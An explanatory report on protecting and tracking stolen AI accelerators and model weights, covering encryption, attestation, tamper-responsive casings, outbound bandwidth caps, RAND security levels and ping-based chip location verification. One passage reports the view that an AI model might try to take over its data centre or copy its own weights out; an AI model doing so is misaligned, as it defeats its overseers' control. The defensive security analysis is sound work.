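# Stolen AI hardware: how it could be recovered, destroyed or isolated

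## What can be stolen, and what recovery, destruction and isolation mean

AI systems run on specialised computers that are expensive, scarce and often subject to export controls. Thieves steal them, smugglers take them to buyers whom the manufacturer is not allowed to supply, and intruders take control of them through a network. The trained AI model on the machine is also worth stealing, and a thief can copy it like any other file. The owner, the manufacturer or a government can respond in three ways. Recovery means returning what was taken to its owner's control. Destruction means making it permanently useless by erasing data, disabling a chip or wrecking the machine. Isolation means leaving it where it is and cutting it off from something it needs, such as a network, electricity, software updates or a key.

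Diversion is the usual word for moving hardware, by theft or smuggling, from its approved owner or destination to another. Recovery is harder to define in smuggling cases, because a smuggled chip often has no wronged owner, since the buyer paid for it and has it. The injured party is the state whose export rule the sale broke, and recovering the chip means seizing it.

### The parts of a compute core

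An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models; the most familiar kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit, or GPU. It is of little use alone. "Compute core", which is not a standard industry term, means here the accelerators, memory, storage and keys that together can run a model. (Security engineers sometimes use the same words for the arithmetic units inside a single chip.)

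The compute core runs a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, judged the weights most worth guarding because they are the product of everything spent on training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who has the weights also needs only hardware to run them and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together. An expert might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

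Each accelerator in a server has its own fast memory, which, unlike a storage drive, loses its contents when the power goes off. A management controller, a small separate computer on the server's main board, lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even while the main processor is off. An intruder who takes over this controller can control the server from below the operating system. The keys are secret numbers. Some unlock encrypted data, and others are stored inside a chip to prove its identity. The identity keys make attestation possible, in which the chip signs a statement about what it is and what software it runs, and a remote server checks the signature.

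Weights are stored on drives in the servers that run the model, in central storage and in backups. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including taking extra, less secure copies. A single forgotten copy can make the protection around the others useless.

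To run a model, a server loads the weights into its accelerators' memory, usually across several chips. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes a model with 675 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), which take up about 675 gigabytes in an 8-bit format. An NVIDIA H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need at least five accelerators. A common server has eight, so one stolen server can hold a complete large model.

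An owner can keep the weights encrypted on the drive and in transit, but ordinary accelerators must decrypt them to calculate. Confidential computing reduces this exposure with hardware features that keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's operator during processing. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was important, but judged the version for GPUs not ready for production in mid-2024. Nearly two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, still found gaps. It points out that the hardware makers' own threat models exclude physical attacks, which a thief who has the machine can carry out.

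### Four kinds of loss

The response depends more on what the other side now holds than on the crime itself. New hardware stolen in transit, from a lorry or a warehouse, contains no weights, so the owner loses money and the thief gains only computing capacity. Police and customs can try to recover it by ordinary means, with help from the carrier and from the manufacturer, which has the serial numbers. Location verification could make recovery easier. It checks where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. The hardware can be destroyed remotely only if the manufacturer has built in an off-switch, a mechanism that stops a chip from working without valid authorization; critics call it a kill switch. To isolate the hardware, the manufacturer can withhold repairs and firmware and software updates, and data centre operators can refuse to host it. Their refusal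 may matter a good deal, because few buildings have the power and cooling that large accelerators need.

A working server stolen with weights on it is a harder problem. The contents of the accelerators' memory vanish once the thief unplugs it, but whether the thief can read the drives depends on whether they were encrypted and where the key is. If the key is in the owner's key management system in another building, the owner can destroy the weights on the missing drive by destroying the key, without knowing where the drive is. This is called cryptographic erasure. It fails if the key travelled with the server or if the thief had already obtained a copy. Much then depends on the enclosure. If it is tamper-evident, an owner who recovers the machine can tell whether someone opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases keys or disables the device as soon as it detects an intrusion.

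Recovering a working server means getting the machine back with some assurance that nobody has read the data on it. Isolating it means revoking its credentials so that it cannot rejoin the owner's network or obtain a key. RAND sorts defences into five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of leading states. Already at the second level, it expects staff to report lost or stolen devices without fear of blame, the company to deactivate those devices remotely, and severe breaches to be reported to the police.

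An army may also steal the hardware. RAND's list of ways to get model weights includes armed break-in and military takeover, and the owner's police cannot help against either. A state may then consider destroying the hardware by sabotage or force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) applies the same idea to hardware that nobody stole. Under this proposal, states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

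When an intruder copies the weights and leaves the hardware in place, the owner can still use the model and may not notice the theft for months. There is no object for the police to return, so recovery can only mean finding the copies and having their holders give them up or delete them. The owner first has to recognize the model, and a model fingerprint, a feature of the weights or of the model's answers that identifies a copy, is meant to help with that. Destruction means deleting every copy, and erasing the original does not affect them. Isolation is most useful early, while data is still flowing out and the owner or the host (the company that runs the data centre) can cut the connection. Afterwards, other hosts have to take the copies down, and manufacturers and states have to keep the holder from getting the hardware needed to run them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two,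 in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral AI in 2024.

An intruder can also take control of a machine without moving it or changing who owns it. Recovery then means regaining control, for instance by reinstalling all software from a trusted reference copy. The owner or host can also wipe the drives. Isolation looks easiest, because the host's staff can unplug the network cable or the power. But it is hard to tell that a machine has been compromised, and whether the intruder copied the model weights before staff disconnected it.

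The party in control might be the model itself. Thiergart argues that laboratories should treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat, since a model might try to take over the data centre or copy itself out of it. She thinks strong containment would delay a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, but that no design could hold it indefinitely. She offered this judgement in a talk, without experimental evidence. The draft standard lists the same danger and says its defences against hostile states overlap substantially with those needed against this threat, but it does not yet include any measures specifically for misaligned models.

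### How long a copy takes

The time available to stop someone copying a model's weights depends on the size of the weights and how fast they can be moved out. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. Its weights are openly available, so it serves here only as an example of size. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up about 1.05 terabytes, which fits on one drive. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries those 8.4 trillion bits in 14 minutes.

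An outbound bandwidth cap limits how fast data may leave a protected network. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the same copy takes about 12 days, but roughly a million characters of plain text can still leave every second, enough to send answers to a great many users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method of attack. The paper adds that text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so a defender who compresses the legitimate traffic can set the cap lower still.

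Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, reported "preliminary" controls that detect and block unusual outbound traffic. The company hoped eventually to set limits on that traffic low enough that someone would probably notice a theft before the thief could finish. The paper is the company's account of its own defences and gives no figures.

RAND's proposed limits are far stricter than 1 megabyte per second. It suggests limiting output to 400 kilobytes an hour on a server where trusted researchers may run any code against the weights. For its fourth security level, it recommends that hardware limit the total data sent over all outgoing connections to a small share of the weights' size per year, for example 5 percent. For the model above, that is 52.5 gigabytes a year, about 600 times less than a cap of 1 megabyte per second would allow. At the fifth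 level, where the network has no outside connection, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any means, including discs, and several people must approve each removal.

Defenders cannot be sure how large the stolen file would be. A model often works tolerably with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which halves the size of the copy. Many large models, including Mistral Large 4, are also mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for any one token. RAND warns that a fraction of such a model might be dangerous, and advises defenders to assume an effective size at most a tenth of the real one. The times below come from simple division and assume that the thief gets all of the permitted flow.

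| What the thief needs | 10 gigabits per second | 1 megabyte per second | 50 gigabytes per month | 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 8 bits (1.05 terabytes) | 14 minutes | 12 days | 21 months | 300 years |
| All weights at 4 bits (525 gigabytes) | 7 minutes | 6 days | 10 to 11 months | 150 years |
| One tenth of the 8-bit size (105 gigabytes) | 84 seconds | 29 hours | 2 months | 30 years |

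On RAND's cautious assumption, the 12 days shrink to little more than one. A cap at that level helps only if the owner would notice a steady leak within a day, whereas the hourly limit would stop a thief even if nobody ever noticed the theft. RAND reports "heated debate" about caps among the experts it interviewed. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that would do little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm that work severely.

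In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues would put a physical bandwidth limit around the machines that hold the weights, and use encrypted physical media for transfers too large for that limit. They concede that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies the same approach to data centers that only run finished models, using strictly partitioned systems and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction.

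A cap on network transfers doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive. Moving the largest transfers onto physical media also creates more shipments that could be stolen, and how safe their data is depends on the encryption and where the key is kept. If the police find a stolen shipment or server, they can return it to its owner, but anyone who has already read the data may still have a copy.

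## The case for making stolen hardware useless to the thief

Recovering a stolen server cannot undo the copying of its data, so many security engineers would protect the data before any theft. They would encrypt it, keep the keys elsewhere, and build a casing that destroys the secrets inside if anyone forces it open. If this is done properly, the owner loses only expensive equipment and does not need to recover it. The protection works immediately and in any country, and it hardly matters who the thief is unless they can defeat it.

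A thief with an encrypted drive and no key faces 2 to the power of 256 possible keys, a 78-digit number, and no computer can try more than a tiny fraction of them. A sensible thief will instead try to steal the key, or to capture the weights while the machine has them decrypted, and most of the engineering concerns those two weak points.

Encryption, however, protects only the data. A thief can still use or sell an accelerator taken from a perfectly encrypted server. To make the chip useless too, a designer must either put it in a casing that disables it or make it stop working unless its authorization licence is renewed.

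### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights contains the best-known plan for this kind of protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (often written SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for a stolen server |
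|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Encryption of the weights, on a best-effort basis |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with all keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Weights in a few central places, on machines that less secure applications do not share |
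| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing that also resists physical attack |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, and no back-up route to a lost key |

RAND also asks for redundant defences at the higher levels, with two independent layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A layer counts as independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed. In their draft standard for level 5, Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

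RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements about what would work, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was not yet possible, but in its 2026 report on inference data centres it holds that operators can build level 5 sites with proven technologies, provided that the sites only run finished models and the operators accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Protecting such a site is a much narrower task than protecting a laboratory where researchers train and alter models every day. For the laboratories, Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028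 or 2029, and want a company to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. They begin with buildings and hardware because a company cannot add these at short notice.

An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the state push for level 5 in a national sprint, partly because AI models will make poorly resourced attackers more capable. The levels are also becoming formal standards. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the American standards institute, lists talks on the level 5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework for data centre security.

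The leading laboratories are still some way below this. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, that a few might have begun on level 4, and that some were much lower. She had to estimate because no laboratory had published its level. In 2026 the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3. It also described a reported breach that April, in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Encrypted drives do not prevent such a breach, because anyone with working credentials can use a running model.

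If these estimates are about right, a server stolen from a leading laboratory today would probably have encrypted drives, with the keys stored elsewhere, but lack the level 4 protection for weights in use.

### From the encrypted drive to the running model

The first decision is where to keep the key to the drive. A careful owner uses a hardware security module, a separate hardened device that performs operations with its keys and never hands out the master key. The server stores at most an encrypted copy of the data key, the one that unlocks its drive, and has to ask for the usable version each time it starts. The exchange usually goes like this:

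1. As the server starts, its chips compute a digest, a short fingerprint, of each piece of firmware and software they load.
2. The owner's key service sends the server a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the digests and the number with its secret identity key. This is the attestation.
4. The service checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, the digests against a list of approved software, and the server against a list of machines the owner still trusts.
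5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key so that only the protected area of that particular chip can read it, and sends it.

Attestation identifies the chip and its software, but not the person who has the machine. An unaltered server can still produce a valid signature after a thief plugs it in. Protection depends on the last check in step 4, so someone has to notice the theft and remove the server from the list. Until then, a key service that accepts requests only from the owner's internal network gives some protection.

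Once the key arrives, the hardest part is protecting the decrypted weights while the server uses them. For confidential computing at level 4, RAND requires that the key that encrypts the weights originate inside the protected area and never leave it. The area must run only audited, signed code that can output only the model's answers. The draft standard goes further and puts the boundary of the protected area at the accelerator itself. Data would travel encrypted from its origin to the accelerator. Only the accelerator would decrypt it, and it would encrypt the data again before the rest of the server could access it.

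NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators do not yet meet that standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, they depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a weakness in that processor can undo the protection. Current accelerators also cannot prevent an intruder from extracting data by combining operations that are each permitted individually. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the owner's need to trust the main processor, but accelerator makers need years to build such features into a product.

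Encrypting everything that moves also uses computing power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on adapting accelerators for arms-control-style agreements, estimates how much for NVIDIA's H100. The estimate assumes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, multiplies that by the bytes a link carries per second, and divides by the chip's 1.98 quadrillion simple operations per second. Encrypting the fast links between accelerators, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3 percent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all traffic to its memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take about 11 percent. Dedicated circuits could reduce these percentages, but designers might still prefer to put the memory inside a protective casing and leave its data unencrypted.

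The accelerators' memory holds its data for a short time after the thief cuts the power. It stores data as small electrical charges that leak away unless the chip keeps refreshing them, and laboratory attacks have exploited this delay. Once the charges have faded, the thief has unreadable drives, accelerators with empty memory and an identity key that the owner no longer accepts.

The owner can then make the stolen data unreadable by deleting its encryption key, a method called cryptographic erasure. Deleting a 256-bit (32-byte) key takes no noticeable time, whereas overwriting a terabyte of weights takes minutes and requires access to the drive. It is hard to be sure that no other copy of the key survives in a backup or an administrator's files, so RAND's level 5 forbids any alternative way to retrieve a key. Under that rule, an owner who deletes a key by mistake also loses the data, so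 it makes sense to give each server's copy of the weights its own key. The owner can then erase the stolen copy without affecting the others.

Even a complete chain leaves some things exposed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that today's AI hardware probably has poor defences against side-channel attacks, in which someone infers a key from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Another RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model. These insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so securing the servers protects only some of them.

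### Casings that destroy the key

The discussion so far assumes that the thief leaves the hardware closed. Someone who opens a running machine may be able to read keys or weights directly from its circuits, and hardware-security researchers want the casing to prevent this.

Petrie and Aarne's report covers the options in the most detail. It concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a proposed design in which a small auditable processor checks how an accelerator is used and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The design is meant to let countries and companies prove that they keep agreements about AI, so its designers have to assume that the machine's owner may cheat. The owner of a stolen server, by contrast, wants the enclosure to keep the thief out. But the thief doesn't expect an inspection, and this changes which kinds of enclosure are useful.

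A tamper-evident enclosure suits inspections. Petrie and Aarne compare it to the seals and cameras that monitor nuclear material. They think it would be quicker and simpler to build than an enclosure that responds to tampering, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. A tamper-evident enclosure deters people who fear discovery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these covert opponents from open ones, who spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A thief with a server in a private workshop is an open opponent. A seal helps only an owner who gets the server back, so it does not support the argument that stolen hardware need not be recovered.

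A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a break-in without anyone having to inspect it. A fine conductor runs back and forth through its walls, and a circuit constantly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. If a hole changes the reading, the circuit erases the keys. Other sensors can detect unusual temperature, radiation, laser light or voltage. Another design fills the casing with radio waves and detects any change in their pattern.

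The maker can also design the casing to disable the accelerator. Only this kind of casing makes the stolen chip worthless as well as its data. O'Gara and colleagues describe deleting a key that the chip needs to start, or calibration values that its connections need to work. More drastic proposals damage the chip physically. Some of those that Petrie and Aarne review could fit existing accelerators, while others need years of work on the chip's design.

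Small protective enclosures have existed for decades, mainly for devices that store cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think leading states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

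The sensors need power, which a thief can cut, so the enclosure has a battery to keep them running while the server is unplugged in a warehouse or on a lorry. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips might even travel with a continuous power supply, as chilled food does in refrigerated lorries. But batteries run down. If the casing is designed to erase its keys when the charge gets low, an owner who stores the server too long will lose them, but if it simply stops monitoring, a thief can wait for the battery to run down before opening it.

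A physically unclonable function, or PUF, avoids the problem. It derives a secret key from the tiny random differences that make each manufactured object unique. Most PUFs use differences between memory cells in a chip, which can't be used to detect whether someone has opened the box around it. An enclosure PUF uses the casing instead, for example a conductive mesh in its walls. Each time the machine starts, it measures the mesh, computes the key from the measurements, and uses the key to decrypt the secrets inside. Nothing stores the key while the power is off. Cutting through the wall changes the mesh, so the measurements no longer give the right key and the secrets stay encrypted permanently. Vincent Immler, one of O'Gara's co-authors, described an enclosure of this type with colleagues in 2018.

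This design works best when the server is unplugged, as it usually is during a theft. It is weaker while the server is running, because the key is then in the chip's circuits, where a skilled attacker might read it. Measuring the casing may also take seconds, while active sensors respond in something like milliseconds. Immler's approach combines the two methods. After deriving the key, the same circuitry switches to active monitoring and deletes the key if it detects an intrusion. This removes the need for a battery, because the sensors run only when the server has power.

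A PUF is less reliable for disabling the chip. The maker could encrypt the accelerator's firmware with the key from the casing, so that the chip cannot start if someone forces the casing open. Petrie and Aarne point out that a well-equipped thief would need to obtain this firmware only once, perhaps from a single dishonest employee, to revive every stolen chip of that type. The weights are safer because the key to one server's copy does not work on any other copy.

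### Heat, cables, repairs and false alarms

The devices with the highest ratings are small and run cool, but an NVIDIA B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the casing has to release while keeping tools out. A casing that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat very well. One that also encloses the cooler needs openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path through and has a shape the sensors can check. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the casing that passes its heat to a second loop at the casing wall.

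An accelerator working on a large model exchanges data with many others over cables, and any data that leaves the casing has to be encrypted. A casing around a whole rack keeps most of these cables inside. It is also quicker to design, because it depends less on the details of each accelerator. However, a thief who defeats it gets everything in the rack.

A larger casing also contains more parts that can fail, and technicians should not open it once it is closed. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare accelerators so that the rack keeps working after a few have failed. Working around failures is easier in a system such as NVIDIA's NVL72, where the accelerators communicate through central switches, than in a grid like Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

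False alarms may be the most expensive problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate that is negligible for one chip can disrupt training in a cluster of thousands. If a cluster has 100,000 accelerators in casings of eight, and each casing raises one false alarm every ten years, the cluster has 1,250 false alarms a year, more than three a day. If an alarm only erases keys, work is interrupted while staff inspect the server and issue new ones. If it destroys the accelerators, the owner loses 10,000 of them a year, a tenth of the cluster, even if nobody tries to steal any. It is therefore much easier to persuade a data centre to accept erasing keys than destroying chips, but erasing keys leaves a thief with working chips.

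Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would consider a 1 to 2 percent extra cost a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, or about 5 percent where regulation required the protection. They also estimate that protection built into the accelerator itself would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected hardware in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts serious work on it. Casings fitted to existing servers could come sooner. Until then, most AI servers that could be stolen will have, at best, encrypted drives inside an ordinary metal case.

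### Destroying media on purpose

Owners also regularly discard drives that have failed or worn out, and a thief may find a box of these easier to reach than a guarded server. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, whose second revision appeared in September 2025, distinguishes three degrees of erasure. "Clearing" a drive overwrites everything that ordinary commands can reach, which defeats simple recovery tools. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even for a modern laboratory. "Destroying" it does the same and also leaves the medium unusable.

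The difference between clearing and purging matters for solid-state drives because they keep spare storage cells that ordinary overwriting does not reach, so fragments of data can survive on a drive that looks empty. Cryptographic erasure can count as purging if the encryption is strong, it covered the sensitive data from the start, and every copy of the key is gone. Similar conditions apply to a stolen server. The 2025 revision leaves most technical detail to other standards, such as IEEE 2883 for storage, and concentrates on how an organisation runs its disposal programme and checks that the erasure worked.

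An AI company can combine methods by deleting the drive's encryption key while the drive is still in the rack and shredding the drive later. Anyone who steals the drive on the way to the shredder then can't read it. The accelerators are too valuable to shred, but the company can usually resell them because their main memory empties without power. Staff still have to deal with the management controller and the network cards, which have small permanent memories that may contain passwords or other credentials.

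The same preparation helps in an emergency, for instance if soldiers are approaching the data centre. Crews of captured ships and aircraft have not always managed to destroy their cipher machines in time, and nobody could shred thousands of drives in an hour. An owner who encrypted everything beforehand and knows where every key is can delete the keys in seconds.

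## The case for tracking chips so that they can be recovered

Encryption can make the data on a stolen server unreadable, but the thief still has working accelerators. Through the Chip Security Act, lawmakers from both American parties want to make exported accelerators traceable, so that somebody notices when one leaves its approved destination and can start looking for it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in May 2025 and leads it there with Bill Foster, a Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton leads a companion bill.

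The Chip Security Act's sponsors worry more about smuggling to China than about burglary. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast argues that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that they don't end up with the Chinese military. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that "we have no idea where they go". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's reply to critics, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

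Tracking helps recovery mainly by revealing sooner that a chip is missing. If inspectors count a customer's chips once a year, a chip that disappears has been gone for six months on average before anyone notices. If the chip normally responds to a server every day, its owner can notice within a day, when the lorry may still be on the road and the warehouse staff may remember who collected the crate.

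Supporters also expect tracking to help honest buyers. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, predicts larger and faster shipments to partner countries once exporters can detect smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a government that fears smuggling through a third country may extend its export controls to every buyer there, but has less reason to do so if the buyers can cheaply prove that they still have their chips.

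### How a ping locates a chip

The Act would accept several ways of checking on a chip, and the most discussed is ping-based location verification, also called delay-based. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank paper from 2024, recommended it over satellite positioning (GPS), which is more precise but easier to fake. The method uses trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, and the chip's identity key. It works as follows:

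1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number, which it could not have known in advance, and sends it back at once.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
4. Half of the measured delay, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be.
5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

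A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip it covers at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Singapore, the nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre. A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China, although it might be in Indonesia.

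In practice, the circle is larger than it needs to be because cables do not run straight, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the radius. The landmark can reduce this error by sending many requests and keeping only the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to prove that the chip is near.

The same reasoning makes the method hard to cheat. A commentary in the Washington Examiner points out that attackers can add delay but cannot remove it. A smuggler in China can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther from the landmark, but cannot make the reply arrive faster than light could carry it. If the circle of a chip's possible locations grows to include a forbidden country, the exporter has a reason to ask questions.

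This protection depends on treating each delay as an upper limit on distance. An analyst who wants a more exact position will convert each delay into a typical distance and look for the point that fits best. Someone can then shift that point by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than to others. A cautious verifier would also assume that signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the speed of radio through air. The 10-millisecond reply would then prove only that the chip is within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

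Fewer than five hundred landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and a firmware update would be enough to prepare the chips. The exact accuracy is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects about 50 miles (80 km). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the best case at about 20 miles.

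Transformer and Dorsey mention a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund refers to working prototypes on the same chip. None of them gives a measured error, and no detailed report of such a trial seems to be public. The accuracy figures therefore come from people who argue for or assess the method, and nobody has shown that they hold for thousands of chips in ordinary data centres, let alone when owners try to cheat.

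Any of these figures would usually be enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but they are much less useful to police who want to recover a particular server. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about 3,300 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000, roughly the area of Slovenia. Investigators would need another lead, such as the internet provider that carried the reply or a list of buildings in the area with enough power for a large cluster.

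### Stolen keys, relays and silence

The ping locates the chip's identity key, which may no longer be in the chip. If someone extracts the key, an ordinary computer near the landmark can sign the replies while the chip works in another country. The signature is valid and the delay is genuine, but they no longer show where the chip is. The method therefore depends on how hard it is to extract the key from an accelerator that the attacker has and can take apart.

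A relay is a computer near the landmark that passes messages on to a distant chip. It does not help a smuggler if the landmark times the signed reply itself, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back. But if a careless design measures the delay with one message and checks the signature with another, the relay can answer the timed message immediately and fetch the signature from the chip later. A relay that uses a line faster than fibre also defeats a verifier who assumes that every signal moves at the speed of fibre.

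Voltgrid News points out that location data cannot show who is using a chip. This matters because Chinese companies can rent accelerators abroad over the internet while the chips stay where they are supposed to be. The US Commerce Department addresses such rentals in separate rules on remote access, which took effect in November 2026.

A chip that does not respond to pings at all is harder to interpret. It may be in China, or it may be switched off, broken, in a crate, behind a new firewall or in a data centre with no outside connection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that pings reveal little during shipping and storage, before anyone has installed the chip, so a tracker hidden in the shipment has to cover that stage. The paper suggests using pings to find anomalies, then sending an inspector or asking the customer to show the machines on video.

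Ordinary interruptions could give inspectors many false alarms. If 1 percent of 100,000 tracked chips are offline on a given day, the exporter has 1,000 chips to explain, and a few hundred smuggled ones could go unnoticed among them. The pattern of outages is more useful than the number, because an innocent explanation becomes much less likely when one customer's whole delivery goes offline in the same week and stays offline.

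Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different method, in which systems from the same installation regularly check whether the others are still there. Because this shows only that the systems are together, not where they are, it would immediately detect the theft of one server but not the smuggling of the entire installation.

Tracking is also of limited use after a loss is discovered, because a thief can stop the chip from reporting. The chip will still work if the thief keeps it off the internet, or wipes the server and doesn't reinstall the reporting software. This kind of tracking is therefore better for detecting a theft than for locating the chip afterward. It tells the owner roughly when the chip disappeared and where it last responded, and the police have to start from there.

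### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA, whose accelerators are most often at issue, already has a product that does part of this. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which relays a Reuters report from December 2025, describes a program that data centre operators could choose to install. It estimates which country a chip is in from the chip's attestation data and the time that messages take to travel to and from NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA presented the program as a tool for monitoring the health and inventory of a customer's machines, and said that it only reads data and cannot disable anything.

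NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it consists of an open-source program on the customer's server that sends readings to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, but provides signed attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips, such as the H100, the software can report where a server seems to be, but it can't provide the signature that would prove which chip sent the response.

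On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud is a company that rents accelerators to other firms. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and customers can use its data to show American export officials what hardware they have and where it is. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

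NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is fewer than the estimated 140,000 smuggled to China in 2024. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked NVIDIA's figure, and that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a customer who refuses.

The requirement will probably work best with companies that want to keep buying from NVIDIA and have little to hide. A front company that buys one large delivery and then disappears has no reason to install the program or leave it running. Even then, the missing data may be useful if NVIDIA checks for it before shipping the next order.

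### What the Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of NVIDIA processors to China. The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a record of the bill's progress, gives the vote as 42 to 0.

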